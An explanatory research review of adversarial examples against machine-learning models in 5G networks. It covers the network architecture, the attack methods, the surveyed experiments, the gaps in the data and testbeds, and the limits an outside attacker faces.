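# Adversarial examples against 5G networks: feasibility and gaps in the research

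## What does machine learning do in a 5G network, and what is an adversarial example?

5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, connects phones, cars, sensors and other equipment by radio to an operator's base stations, and through them to the internet. Researchers and manufacturers have proposed using machine learning for many tasks in these networks, such as decoding weak signals, sharing out capacity and identifying traffic that looks like an attack. A model learns how to do these tasks from data instead of following a formula written by an engineer. Someone can make a trained model give a wrong output by deliberately altering its input, often very slightly. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation. Researchers have studied this weakness mostly in image classifiers. Whether anyone could get an adversarial example into a mobile network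 depends first on where the models are in the network and what data reach them.

### One connection, from phone to internet

A phone (a user device, or UE in the standards) exchanges radio signals with a nearby base station, called a gNB in the 5G standards. The base stations and their controllers form the radio access network, or RAN. The RAN connects to the core network, which verifies subscribers' identities, tracks devices as they move and routes their data. *4.1 Overall Architecture*, a chapter of the radio standard from 3GPP, the consortium that writes the mobile specifications, defines two links from every gNB to the core, one to the Access and Mobility Management Function (AMF) and one to the User Plane Function (UPF).

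Before any video plays, the phone has to register with the network using signalling, the control messages that set up and manage the connection. The gNB forwards these messages to the AMF, whose duties in 3GPP's *6.2 Network Function Functional description* include registration, authentication and mobility. Once the core has set up a session, the video's packets, which are user traffic, travel between the internet, the UPF and the gNB without passing through the AMF.

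A single radio signal carries both packets and control messages between the phone and the base station. The receiver samples the wave millions of times a second and records each sample as a pair of numbers, the in-phase and quadrature components (I/Q samples), which together give the wave's strength and phase. It recovers the packets and control messages only after decoding these samples. The gNB also decides which device may transmit when, and it encrypts data, according to School of Specs' *38.300v19.3.0*, a guide to the same standard. Encryption hides what the packets contain but doesn't stop a second transmitter from adding energy to the wave.

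One vendor supplies the hardware and software of a traditional base station together as a closed product. O-RAN, a design from an industry alliance, divides the base station into a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit for fast signal processing and scheduling, and a central unit for slower connection management, with open interfaces between them. It also adds two controllers, called RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs), that can run other companies' software. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) says the near-real-time controller works on a time scale of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the non-real-time controller handles anything slower. Applications on the near-real-time controller are called xApps, and those on the non-real-time controller are called rApps.

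*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes how these parts communicate. xApps collect measurements and send commands over the E2 interface, rApps work through R1, and the slow controller passes policies to the fast one over A1. The measurements include throughput, packet loss, signal strength and the share of radio resources in use. Machine learning is part of the plan. The alliance's specification, which the European standards institute ETSI publishes as *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), lists "AI enabled RAN intelligence" among its objectives.

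An xApp cannot decode signals, because a 5G time slot lasts a millisecond or less and the xApp's controller needs at least ten milliseconds to respond. A model that decodes signals has to run in the base station or the phone itself. In the core network, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) supplies analytics and predictions to other functions. *On Attacking Future 5G Networks with Adversarial Examples* (Zolotukhin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) names it as one component that an attacker would have to reach to access a model's internals.

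### The tasks

Their survey catalogues dozens of proposals for learned components. The tasks below recur in the research on attacks.

| Task | Usual place | Input to the model | What the output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel estimation | Receiver in base station or phone | Received pilots, which are reference signals whose original form the receiver knows | How the receiver corrects for distortion along the path |
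| Neural receiver | Receiver in base station or phone | Received samples of pilots and data | The symbols or bits that the receiver passes on |
| Modulation recognition | Receiver | I/Q samples, or statistics computed from them | How the receiver translates the wave into bits |
| Beam selection | Base station | Signal strength on a few beams, pilots, or device position | The direction in which the antennas concentrate energy |
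| Power allocation | Base station | Device positions or channel measurements | The transmission power for each device |
| Slicing | RAN controllers and core | Past load, arriving packets, or a device's service needs | Which virtual network a device joins, and how much capacity each one gets |
| Mobility prediction | RAN controllers and core | Past movements and requests | Preparation for a device's next cell, and where the network stores popular content |
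| Intrusion detection | Core or RAN | Features of traffic flows or radio signals | Which traffic or device the operator flags or blocks |

Walls, distance and movement weaken and delay a radio signal, and the receiver must work out how the signal has changed before it can read the data. One channel estimator in the survey is a convolutional neural network, the type common in image recognition. It estimates the channel from the received pilots and is trained to minimise the squared error between its estimate and the true channel. Other proposals infer the base-station-to-phone channel from measurements made in the opposite direction, on the reasoning that both signals cross the same surroundings. A neural receiver can skip the separate channel estimate. In a simple design, the network takes one received block of pilots and one of data and returns the transmitted symbols.

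Modulation is the scheme by which a transmitter maps bits onto the strength and phase of a wave. *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) recounts that recognising modulation from the signal alone began as a military problem, and lists it among the established functions of 5G. But a standard 5G base station already tells the phone which modulation to expect, so the task is less central to an ordinary connection than the volume of research on it might suggest. *Wild Networks* also studies how to predict channel quality. Phones measure how well they receive the base station and report a number, the Channel Quality Indicator. Frequent reports use capacity and quickly go out of date, so a model can forecast the next value from earlier ones, which the phone itself produces.

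A base station with many antennas can focus its energy into narrow beams. Beam selection is slow if the station has to try every beam, so a model can predict the best one from measurements of a handful or, in another proposal, from satellite positioning and lidar data. For power allocation, conventional optimisation algorithms already solve the problem, but a neural network can learn to approximate their solutions with less computation, in one case using only the devices' positions.

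Slicing divides one physical network into virtual networks with different guarantees. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, video streaming needs high bandwidth but tolerates some packet loss, while a medical service may need little bandwidth but tolerate no loss. Some models forecast each slice's load from its history. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a score. One such model takes the number of packets that have arrived in each slice as input, sets the bandwidths, and receives a score for spectral efficiency and user experience. The packets come from customers' devices, so customers can influence the input just by using the service.

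The survey describes mobility prediction as part of a caching scheme that forecasts where users will go and what they will request, and stores content accordingly. A network could use the same kind of forecast to prepare a handover, the transfer of a connection from one cell to the next. An intrusion detector that classifies hostile traffic as harmless lets another attack through, whereas a wrong beam or power level only degrades service.

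### Adversarial examples

Apruzzese and colleagues give a definition that suits networks well. Let $x$ be the raw data, $F_x$ the features that the network computes from it, and $M$ the trained model. A perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if

$$M(F_{x+\delta}) \neq M(F_x),$$

although the right answer has not changed. Many laboratory attacks instead alter the features directly and look for $M(F_x + \delta) \neq M(F_x)$. With images the two often coincide, because the pixels are both the data and the features. In a network they can come apart. A subscriber can send more packets or longer ones, but cannot reach into the operator's system and lower the "mean packet interval" while leaving every related feature alone. An attack on features may therefore describe an input that no phone could ever produce.

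How does an attacker find $\delta$? The classic recipe is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is about input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ records how fast the loss rises as each element of the input increases. The method moves every element by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

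$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

A toy case shows why this works. Take a linear classifier with four inputs and the weights $w = (2, -1, 1, -2)$. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and calls the traffic hostile if the score is positive and harmless if it is negative. Some hostile flow has a score of $+0.3$. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1 and wants the score down, so each change goes against the sign of its weight: $\delta = (-0.1, +0.1, -0.1, +0.1)$, which is exactly what the formula yields here. The score moves by

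$$w \cdot \delta = -0.2 - 0.1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = -0.6$$

and lands at $-0.3$. The classifier now calls the flow harmless.

Random changes of the same size mostly fail. Only three of the sixteen ways to choose the four signs lower the score by more than 0.3. In the other thirteen, the changes partly cancel or raise the score. The average shift over all sixteen is zero.

The gap widens quickly with the number of inputs. If $n$ inputs have weights of average size $m$, the worst-case shift is $\varepsilon m n$, while the typical shift from random signs grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. If the classifier has 1,000 inputs of equal weight and the score is still half the worst-case shift, the shift from a random pattern would have to be almost sixteen standard deviations from its average to flip the decision, compared with about one for four inputs. Radio receivers process long runs of samples, so by this argument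 they are closer to the case with 1,000 inputs.

Real classifiers behave in much the same way. On handwritten digits with brightness between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25. A logistic regression model, which is linear apart from its last step, misclassified 1.6% of the original threes and sevens and 99% of the altered ones. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training on altered images cut that figure to 17.9%, but training on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving it at 86.2%.

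It is less clear whether linearity also explains why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly around an input. The path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces, more than paths in random directions did. So the toy case explains how small changes add up and why a chosen direction works better than a random one, but it is not a full theory of neural networks.

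If the loss surface bends, one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write $S$ for the set of perturbations that the attacker may use and $\alpha$ for the step size. With the gradient taken afresh at each point $x^t$, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

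The operator $\Pi_{x+S}$ pulls the result back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the allowed region. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step version of this procedure. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will find much better perturbations. A 5G defence that has been shown to withstand only the one-step method has therefore passed an easy test.

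Both methods compute a new perturbation for every input. That is awkward for a radio attacker, who seldom sees a signal before the receiver does. A universal perturbation avoids the problem: it is one fixed vector $v$ that works on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, require two things of it:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

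Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the classifier's label for $x$, $\xi$ limits the size of $v$, and $\delta$ (in their notation a number, not a perturbation) is the share of inputs on which $v$ may fail. Their algorithm goes through a set of sample images. Whenever $v$ fails on one, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would flip that image's label, adds it to $v$, and shrinks the sum back to the permitted size. It stops once $v$ fools the classifier on enough of the images.

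A single vector changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen images, depending on the network. It altered pixels by at most 10 brightness levels, in images whose brightest values averaged about 250. A vector computed for one network, VGG-19, also fooled each of five others on more than half the images. A vector computed from only 500 sample images fooled one network on over 30% of new ones. These experiments used images, where an attacker can change each pixel by an exact amount, but an attacker can't control a radio wave that precisely.

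The formulas have to be adapted for mobile networks. Image studies usually cap the change to any single pixel. A transmitter has a power budget instead, so radio studies tend to state the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which is the perturbation's power divided by the legitimate signal's power, in decibels. At −20 dB, the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power. What counts as a successful attack also depends on the task. Modulation recognition and intrusion detection choose between labels, so an attack succeeds if it makes the model choose the wrong one. Channel estimation and power allocation return numbers, and Zolotukhin and colleagues point out that such regression tasks have no natural margin to cross. The attacker can still use the same formulas to increase the loss, but somebody has to decide how much extra error counts as a success. Lost throughput is a more informative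 measure than a change in the model's output.

All three methods also need gradients or repeated access to the model's outputs. An attacker who can't see the model's internals can train a surrogate model, which imitates the target, and hope that perturbations computed on the surrogate also work on the target.

### Poisoning, jamming and protocol exploits

Adversarial examples target a trained model, whereas poisoning corrupts the training data. Zolotukhin and colleagues distinguish poisoning that makes a model useless from poisoning that plants a backdoor, where the model works normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger. They argue that in 5G either kind would require a serious flaw in how the operator handles its data, such as training on data from an untrusted source, so they consider adversarial examples the more realistic threat. That judgement is weaker where an operator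 keeps retraining a model on live traffic, because any customer then contributes to the training data.

Jamming is harder to distinguish from an adversarial attack. A jammer transmits noise or interference to drown out a signal, and it works even against receivers that don't use machine learning. An attacker who sends an adversarial perturbation over the air also transmits on top of someone else's signal, and Zolotukhin and colleagues observe that the effect, a drop in data rate, usually looks the same. The difference is that the attacker shapes the perturbation to exploit the weaknesses of a particular model. If noise of equal power does as much damage, shaping the perturbation gave the attacker no advantage.

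A protocol exploit uses an error in the signalling rules or in the software that implements them, for example by sending a malformed message that crashes a base station. Replacing every learned model in the network with a conventional algorithm would leave adversarial examples without a target, but protocol exploits and jamming would still largely work.

### Four test settings

How much an experiment can establish depends heavily on its setting, and the weakest setting is a dataset. Researchers alter stored samples and feed them to a model. They use RadioML, a public collection of synthetic radio signals at different noise levels, to test modulation recognition, and collections of recorded traffic such as CICIDS18 to test intrusion detection. A successful attack shows that the model makes errors on the altered samples, but not whether anyone could deliver them to a model in a working network.

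In a simulation, software imitates the radio path, the devices or the network's response. Researchers use dedicated simulators such as OMNeT++ or write standard channel models in Python or Matlab. A simulation can show how a machine learning model's wrong output reduces throughput, but the result is only as accurate as the simulated surroundings. A laboratory testbed has real radios, real network software or both, isolated from the public. Zolotukhin and colleagues call it the most realistic of the options they consider, but also the most expensive and the hardest to scale up.

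The remaining setting is an operational network with paying customers. When Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2022, no real 5G system with machine learning was available for research of this kind. Several operators told them that non-disclosure agreements covered the equipment, and the researchers considered attacking a live network unethical.

One publication can include tests in several settings. Gajjar and colleagues attacked their interference-recognition xApp on a testbed that transmitted over the air, but tested their power-saving rApp with an emulator. An emulator generates the network's behaviour in software, so the rApp result belongs with the simulations. A single experiment can also mix settings. If researchers record a signal from real radios and add the perturbation to the file afterwards, they have tested the perturbation only on a dataset.

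## Which attacks have surveys found, and what have researchers left untested?

The most detailed inventory of adversarial examples against 5G is a survey that Zolotukhin and colleagues published on 30 December 2022. They knew of no single document that covered the whole subject, so theirs covers proposed uses of machine learning, ten datasets, the main attack algorithms and six software toolkits that implement them. A single table then lists the attacks that researchers had tried on models for mobile networks, with fourteen entries in nine categories.

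### The attacks on record

A white-box attacker knows the internals of the target model. A black-box attacker doesn't, but can observe the model's outputs or send it queries. The table below condenses the one in the survey. Where an entry covers both kinds of attacker, the last column lists what the black-box attacker needs. The white-box attacker also has at least the model.

| Target | Attacker's aim | Route | Attacker | What the attacker must know or see |
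|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation recognition | Wrong label | Radio | Both | Examples of the channel to the receiver; the model's labels |
| Channel coding | Decoding errors | Radio | Both | How the channel varies; the set of possible messages |
| Beam selection | Wrong beam, or one of the worst | Radio | White-box | The model, its predictions and the measured signal strengths |
| Beam selection | Wrong estimate of the data rate | Cloud computer | White-box | The model and the combined input from all base stations |
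| Channel estimation | Wrong picture of the channel | Radio | White-box | The model, the phone's compressed report and the channel to the base station |
| Power allocation | Total above the station's limit | False satellite positions | Both | Device positions; the model's outputs |
| Power allocation | Lower data rates | Radio | White-box | The model and every channel between station and devices |
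| Power allocation (reinforcement learning) | Lower total data rate | Radio | Black-box | Signal quality on each channel; the resulting total rate |
| Scheduling | Any wrong decision | Radio | Black-box | The model's exact input, the channel to its sensor, and whether devices transmit |
| Slicing | Pass as an authenticated device | Radio | Black-box | Other devices' signals; the model's decisions |
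| Slicing | Get fake requests served | Network | Black-box | Free capacity; how many fake requests succeed |
| Slicing | Crowd out real requests | Network | Black-box | Free capacity; whether other users' requests succeed |
| Intrusion detection | Pass botnet traffic as legitimate | Network | Black-box | Changes that leave the traffic working; the verdict on each flow |
| Localisation | Wrong travel time | False GPS positions | Both | GPS tracks; the model's outputs |

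Eight of the fourteen attacks use a signal broadcast over the air. Two more feed the model false satellite positions, three send requests or traffic through the network, and one changes the model's input inside the cloud computer that processes it. None of the fourteen targets an O-RAN application, the core's analytics function (NWDAF) or a model that predicts handovers. Two of the attacks have little to do with an ordinary 5G connection. The localisation attack misleads a model that estimates travel times, a service that could run over any network. The scheduling attack concerns a shared band, where a separate sensor detects radar and signals the base station to leave the channel.

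Researchers have favoured radio partly for convenience. *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens* (Usama, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) took all three of its targets from the physical layer, which turns bits into waves and back, because research there was the most mature and had open models with accessible data. The choice of targets also reflects the interests of a few research groups. Yalin Sagduyu co-wrote eight of the sixteen papers cited in the table.

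Some attacks labeled "black-box" make assumptions that favor the attacker. In the scheduling entry, the attacker doesn't know the model but knows its exact input. Only the black-box attack on channel coding requires access to neither the model nor its decisions. Two other attacks use feedback that a customer might plausibly get anyway, namely whether the attacker's own requests succeed or its own traffic gets through. The remaining eleven require the model, its input or output, or information about how other users are faring.

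### What a typical test involved

The modulation and channel coding entries both draw on Usama and colleagues, whose case studies illustrate the evidence behind the table. Their first target was a convolutional network that recognises modulation. They trained it on the eight digital schemes in RML2016.10a, a version of the RadioML dataset with 220,000 examples of eleven modulation schemes, because mobile standards have been digital since 2G. The attacker had complete knowledge of the model and used the Carlini and Wagner method, an optimisation that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Accuracy dropped distinctly, most clearly for strong signals, which the classifier normally handles best.

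The second target was a channel autoencoder, in which one neural network in the transmitter learns to turn messages into signals and another in the receiver learns to turn the signals back into messages. The designer trains the two together. Usama and colleagues began with random noise and adjusted it until it activated the layers of the receiver's network as strongly as possible. They needed the model to do this, but they did not need any particular message, which makes the attack more suitable for an outsider than one that has to compute a new perturbation for each signal. In their simulation, the resulting perturbation often caused more block errors than conventional jamming.

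For the third study, the researchers added reinforcement learning and a noisy feedback channel to the autoencoder, and assumed that the attacker did not know the model. They ran the system for 600 rounds of communication and added 200 perturbations that had worked in the second study between rounds 200 and 400. The receiver's accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80% and recovered once the attack stopped. This is limited evidence for black-box attacks, because the new target had the same basic architecture as the model used to design the perturbations. An attacker targeting an operator's proprietary receiver would not have such a similar model to work with.

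Apruzzese and colleagues compared seventeen papers from 2018 to 2021 and criticised several for assuming too much. Nine papers considered both white-box and black-box attackers, four only white-box attackers and four only black-box ones. Thirteen placed some constraint on the perturbation, while the other four, including one by Usama and colleagues, let the attacker apply any perturbation. Seven papers assessed defences, and ten used public data, usually a single dataset. Only three papers constrained the perturbation, assessed defences and also used public data.

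At least three of the seventeen papers study the poisoning of training data, not adversarial examples in the sense used here. A paper gets a tick for constrained perturbations if the researchers imposed any limit, even a power cap in a simulation. The seventeen papers also can't be added to the sixteen behind the survey's table, because some work, including that of Usama and colleagues, appears in both. The comparison does show that one type of attacker is missing, one who controls only their own devices and sees neither the model nor its output. Apruzzese and colleagues call this attacker myopic and built their own study around it.

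### The gaps that the 2022 survey named

In their survey, Zolotukhin and colleagues wrote that there were still few studies, that the data were "somewhat synthetic", and that the attack algorithms were mostly limited to the fast gradient sign method, surrogate models and a few ways of making universal perturbations. The last criticism is slightly overstated. According to their own survey, one power allocation study used projected gradient descent, and Usama and colleagues had used the stronger Carlini and Wagner method.

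The complaint about toolkits is more serious. The survey reviews six Python libraries of ready-made attacks: Cleverhans, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox, DeepSec, Advertorch and Advbox. None includes an algorithm for making universal perturbations without access to the model. Yet Zolotukhin and colleagues argue that this kind of attack is an outsider's best chance, because an outsider sees neither the model's input nor its output.

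One of the published algorithms of this kind trains a surrogate model, computes a separate perturbation for each available sample, and stacks the results in a matrix. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the perturbations vary most, and the attacker scales that single vector to the power limit. Anyone who wanted to test this on a 5G model had to write the code, whereas a white-box attack took a few lines. Ready-made code can contain errors, though. The survey mentions reports that several of the attacks and defences in DeepSec were implemented incorrectly and gave misleading results.

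The survey also names three tasks that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet attacked: channel estimation, channel decoding and jamming detection. Its table lists attacks under the first two, so for those tasks the claim holds only for certain models. The attack listed under channel estimation targets channel feedback, in which a phone measures the channel, compresses the measurement with one neural network and sends it to the base station, where a second network reconstructs it. The attack makes the reconstruction wrong. The untested estimators have to infer something that nobody has measured, for example the full downlink channel from uplink measurements at a few antennas. Under decoding, the table lists attacks on autoencoders, while the untested models decode conventional error-correcting codes.

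Even the narrower claim was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. The same group had been running the missing experiments and published them in IEEE Access as *On Assessing Vulnerabilities of the 5G Networks to Adversarial Examples* (Zolotukhin, Miraghaie and colleagues, 2022).

### Sixteen algorithms against eight models

The experiments covered all three missing tasks, along with modulation recognition and beam selection. The team rebuilt eight models from published descriptions and attacked each with nine white-box algorithms, seven black-box algorithms and random noise. They set the perturbation's size at 1%, 10% or 100% of the average signal strength, measured as the length of the sample vector. Because power grows with the square of that length, these sizes correspond to perturbation-to-signal ratios of −40, −20 and 0 dB.

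The table shows the outcome at 10%, calculated from the baselines and relative changes in the paper. "Data rate" is the theoretical rate as a share of the rate possible with perfect channel knowledge or the ideal beam. For the three decoders, a higher figure is worse.

| Task | Measure | No attack | Random noise | Best white-box attack | Best black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation recognition | Accuracy | 55.2% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 19.3% |
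| Channel estimation | Data rate | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Beam selection from a quarter of the beams | Data rate | 98.2% | 98.2% | 91.4% | 93.7% |
| Beam selection from a lower frequency band | Data rate | 87.0% | 86.3% | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| Decoding, convolutional code | Bit errors | 4.1% | 4.3% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| Decoding, LDPC code | Bit errors | 7.8% | 8.1% | 16.2% | 13.7% |
| Decoding, polar code | Bit errors | 10.9% | 11.1% | 16.4% | 11.4% |
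| Jamming detection | Accuracy | 100% | 92.2% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

Random noise of this size did very little, except to the jamming detector, so the damage comes from the shape of the perturbation. The damage varied enormously between models, even between the two beam selectors. The one that measures a quarter of the beams lost about 7% of its data rate, while the one that infers the best millimetre-wave beam from a channel at 3.5 GHz lost 63%. A network designer could reasonably take this as a reason to prefer the first method, and it is also a reason to distrust general statements about whether 5G models are fragile.

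At the lowest power tested, a ten-thousandth of the signal's, the best attack cut modulation accuracy from 55% to 43%. No black-box attack affected the jamming detector at that power, but one white-box attack made it report jamming where there was none. At the highest power tested, equal to the signal's, carefully designed attacks had less of an advantage over noise in some tasks. Noise alone reduced modulation accuracy to about 14%, and the best attacks reduced it to zero.

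Zolotukhin and colleagues measured bit errors and data rates as well as wrong labels, which makes their results more useful than most. They also covered targets missing from earlier studies and used far stronger algorithms. But they put the perturbations straight into the models' inputs instead of sending them over a radio path, and some of the black-box algorithms query the target repeatedly. One of these, HopSkipJump, took so long that the team had to change its default settings. They concede that an outsider should have neither the exact inputs nor the outputs. None of the sixteen algorithms produces a universal perturbation, which the team considered the most realistic attack but left for future work.

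### The data behind the results

Operators seldom release network data, for privacy and security reasons. When a research group gets access through a partnership, others usually can't use the data to check or extend the work. None of the ten datasets listed in the survey comes from an operator's 5G network. Several are computer-generated radio channels, and others contain Wi-Fi traffic, botnet traffic, records from a corporate research centre or readings from sensor networks.

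RadioML, the most popular dataset for modulation recognition, consists of real voice and text that its creators modulated and then passed through a simulated radio path with fading, drifting clocks and random noise. Some of its signals have a hundredth of the noise's power, which probably explains why the classifier in the IEEE Access experiments was only 55% accurate before any attack. The channel estimation and beam selection data came from DeepMIMO, which traces simulated rays through a modelled scene. For channel estimation, the scene was a small room with two tables and antennas across part of the ceiling. The decoders were tested on random messages of 50 bits, or 16 for the polar code, with simulated noise added, whereas data blocks in a real 5G connection can be thousands of bits long.

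The jamming detection data came from real equipment, in experiments with drone communications, though such measurements rarely involve more than a few transmitters and receivers. DeepSlice, a dataset for assigning devices to network slices, is probably easier to classify than real demand, because its creators followed the characteristics of the three standard types of 5G service. Apruzzese and colleagues matched the original model's perfect accuracy on it.

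Testing on shared datasets also exaggerates how well black-box attacks work. Usama and colleagues note that a perturbation is likely to transfer between models trained on data from the same distribution. Researchers meet this condition automatically when they train the surrogate and the target on the same public dataset. An attacker outside an operator's network may not have data from the same distribution as the target's, and tests on public data can't show how much less effective the attack would be without it.

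Some later work addresses the shortage. *Obtaining physical layer data of latest generation networks for investigating adversary attacks* (2024) is about collecting such data. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025) uses 5G wireless data to study models that predict numbers, which researchers had neglected in favour of classifiers.

### What later surveys add

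The largest of the later surveys is *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), published in IEEE Communications Surveys and Tutorials. It covers signal processing, resource allocation, network management and intrusion detection, and focuses mostly on classifiers. It includes one target missing from the 2022 table, a neural receiver that recovers the bits of several users directly from an OFDM signal, which spreads data over many narrow frequencies and is used in 5G. Adversarial perturbations significantly increased the receiver's bit error rate. The survey also cites a test of universal perturbations beyond radio signals, on classifiers of network traffic.

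Many of the most striking figures in the surveys come from neighbouring fields. Perturbations at about −18 dB fooled a Wi-Fi positioning system more than 90% of the time. Attacks on models trained with well-known computer network datasets succeeded in 63% to 100% of cases, and in another study, altered traffic evaded an intrusion detector up to 35.7% of the time. These results make similar weaknesses in 5G more plausible, but none of them came from a 5G system. Wang and colleagues note that 5G equipment with machine learning is too scarce for researchers to assess the risk in advance, as Apruzzese and colleagues had found a year earlier.

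Researchers have also made some progress with universal perturbations against radio models. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026), a paper on attacks against wireless autoencoders, cites a universal attack on power allocation and another on modulation classifiers that works across whole classes of signals. Neither is in the 2022 table. Autoencoders remain a popular target, most recently in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026). This focus is somewhat odd, because current 5G standards specify their codes and modulation schemes and leave no place for a learned replacement. Gajjar and colleagues' testbed attacks on O-RAN applications have begun to fill one of the larger gaps in the table.

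The papers that Apruzzese and colleagues compared contained little about defences. The Jyväskylä group behind the 2022 survey covered them in *On Protection of the Next-Generation Mobile Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Zolotukhin, Zhang and Hämäläinen, 2024). Other surveys cover 6G. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in 6G Network-Assisted IoT Systems* (2024) adds satellites, reflecting surfaces that steer radio waves, and systems that transmit the meaning of a message instead of its exact bits to the list of possible targets. Its evidence on whether adversarial attacks outperform jamming comes from simulations. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has an even broader scope, which includes eavesdropping, radio sensing and distributed computing.

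Researchers have identified new targets faster than they have made their tests realistic. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 studies, published between 2017 and 2026, on protecting vehicles, power grids and other machines that depend on mobile networks. It names adversarial machine learning and tampering with models as the main security concern for radio access networks built around AI. It considers five groups of problems unsolved, including data and evaluation, which Zolotukhin and colleagues also complained about in 2022.

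## What can an attacker outside the network see and control?

An attacker outside a mobile network can see and control much less than someone attacking an image classifier in a laboratory, who usually has the picture and the model's label and can change any pixel. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) describes the obstacles, and a survey by Zolotukhin and colleagues lists the same ones. The attacker doesn't receive what the base station receives, because the signal reaches them by a different path. They don't see the model's output, because the network uses it internally. They can change the input only indirectly, by adding their own transmission to whatever is already on the air.

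### The signal at the receiver

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, describe these obstacles in equations that also fit a phone and a base station. If the phone transmits samples $x$, the base station and the attacker receive

$$r_{\text{station}} = H_1 x + n_1, \qquad r_{\text{attacker}} = H_2 x + n_2.$$

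Each $H$ is a channel, meaning the weakening and phase shift that the path imposes on the signal, and each $n$ is noise. If the attacker transmits a perturbation $\delta$, the base station receives

$$r'_{\text{station}} = H_1 x + H_3\,\delta + n_1.$$

The gradient methods need $r_{\text{station}}$, but the attacker has only $r_{\text{attacker}}$. Part of $n_1$ arises in the base station's electronics, where no outsider can measure it. The attacker must also know $H_3$, the channel from their antenna to the base station, because that channel alters the perturbation before it reaches the station.

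In the four-input classifier from the introduction to adversarial examples, the perturbation $(-0.1, +0.1, -0.1, +0.1)$ lowered the score from $+0.3$ to $-0.3$. A phase error of half a cycle reverses every sign in the perturbation, which raises the score to $+0.9$ instead. If the attacker transmits the pattern over and over, a delay of one sample has the same effect. A perturbation with the right shape but the wrong phase or timing can therefore make the model more confident in the correct answer.

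Many studies leave out $H_3$. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) adds the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas, and describes its finding as a weakness in the receiver model, not a feasible over-the-air attack. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* also adds the perturbation to the received signal without a channel of its own in its equations, although its title calls the attack physical.

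### Changing the record or changing the traffic

Attacks through network traffic face a similar gap between changing the features, $M(F_x + \delta)$, and changing the process that produces them, $M(F_{x+\delta})$, as described in the introduction to adversarial examples. Researchers call the first change a feature-space perturbation and the second a problem-space perturbation.

Suppose a phone sends ten packets of 600 bytes over two seconds. The operator's software summarises them in a flow record that lists 10 packets, 6,000 bytes, a duration of 2 seconds, and the addresses and ports. The operator uses this record to calculate a rate of 3,000 bytes per second and an average gap of 0.22 seconds between packets. The attacker has found that the model would classify the flow differently if it lasted four seconds.

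In feature space, the attacker changes only the flow's duration, from two seconds to four. No phone could produce the resulting record, because it still lists a rate of 3,000 bytes per second for 6,000 bytes sent over four seconds. To produce a real four-second flow, the phone has to delay its packets. This lowers the rate to 1,500 bytes per second and doubles the average gap between packets, and either change may return the model to its original classification. If one gap is too long, the software closes the record and starts another, so the model receives two short flows instead of a single long flow.

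Other fields are even harder to change. In a flow-record example from Apruzzese and colleagues, the network assigns the phone's address and the service provider determines the port. The researchers also treat duration as outside the attacker's deliberate control, because it depends on how the operator's software divides traffic into flows. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), which Apruzzese co-wrote, however, suggests that malware could lengthen a flow by adding delays. In both papers, the attacker can send more packets or pad them with junk. But padding can also change the duration, move some packets into other records and alter the server's replies.

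*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for a problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered object must still work as intended, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Pierazzi and colleagues call unintended changes, such as the lower byte rate in the example, side-effect features. An attack on features can ignore these conditions and side effects, so its success rate overstates what an attacker could achieve with real traffic.

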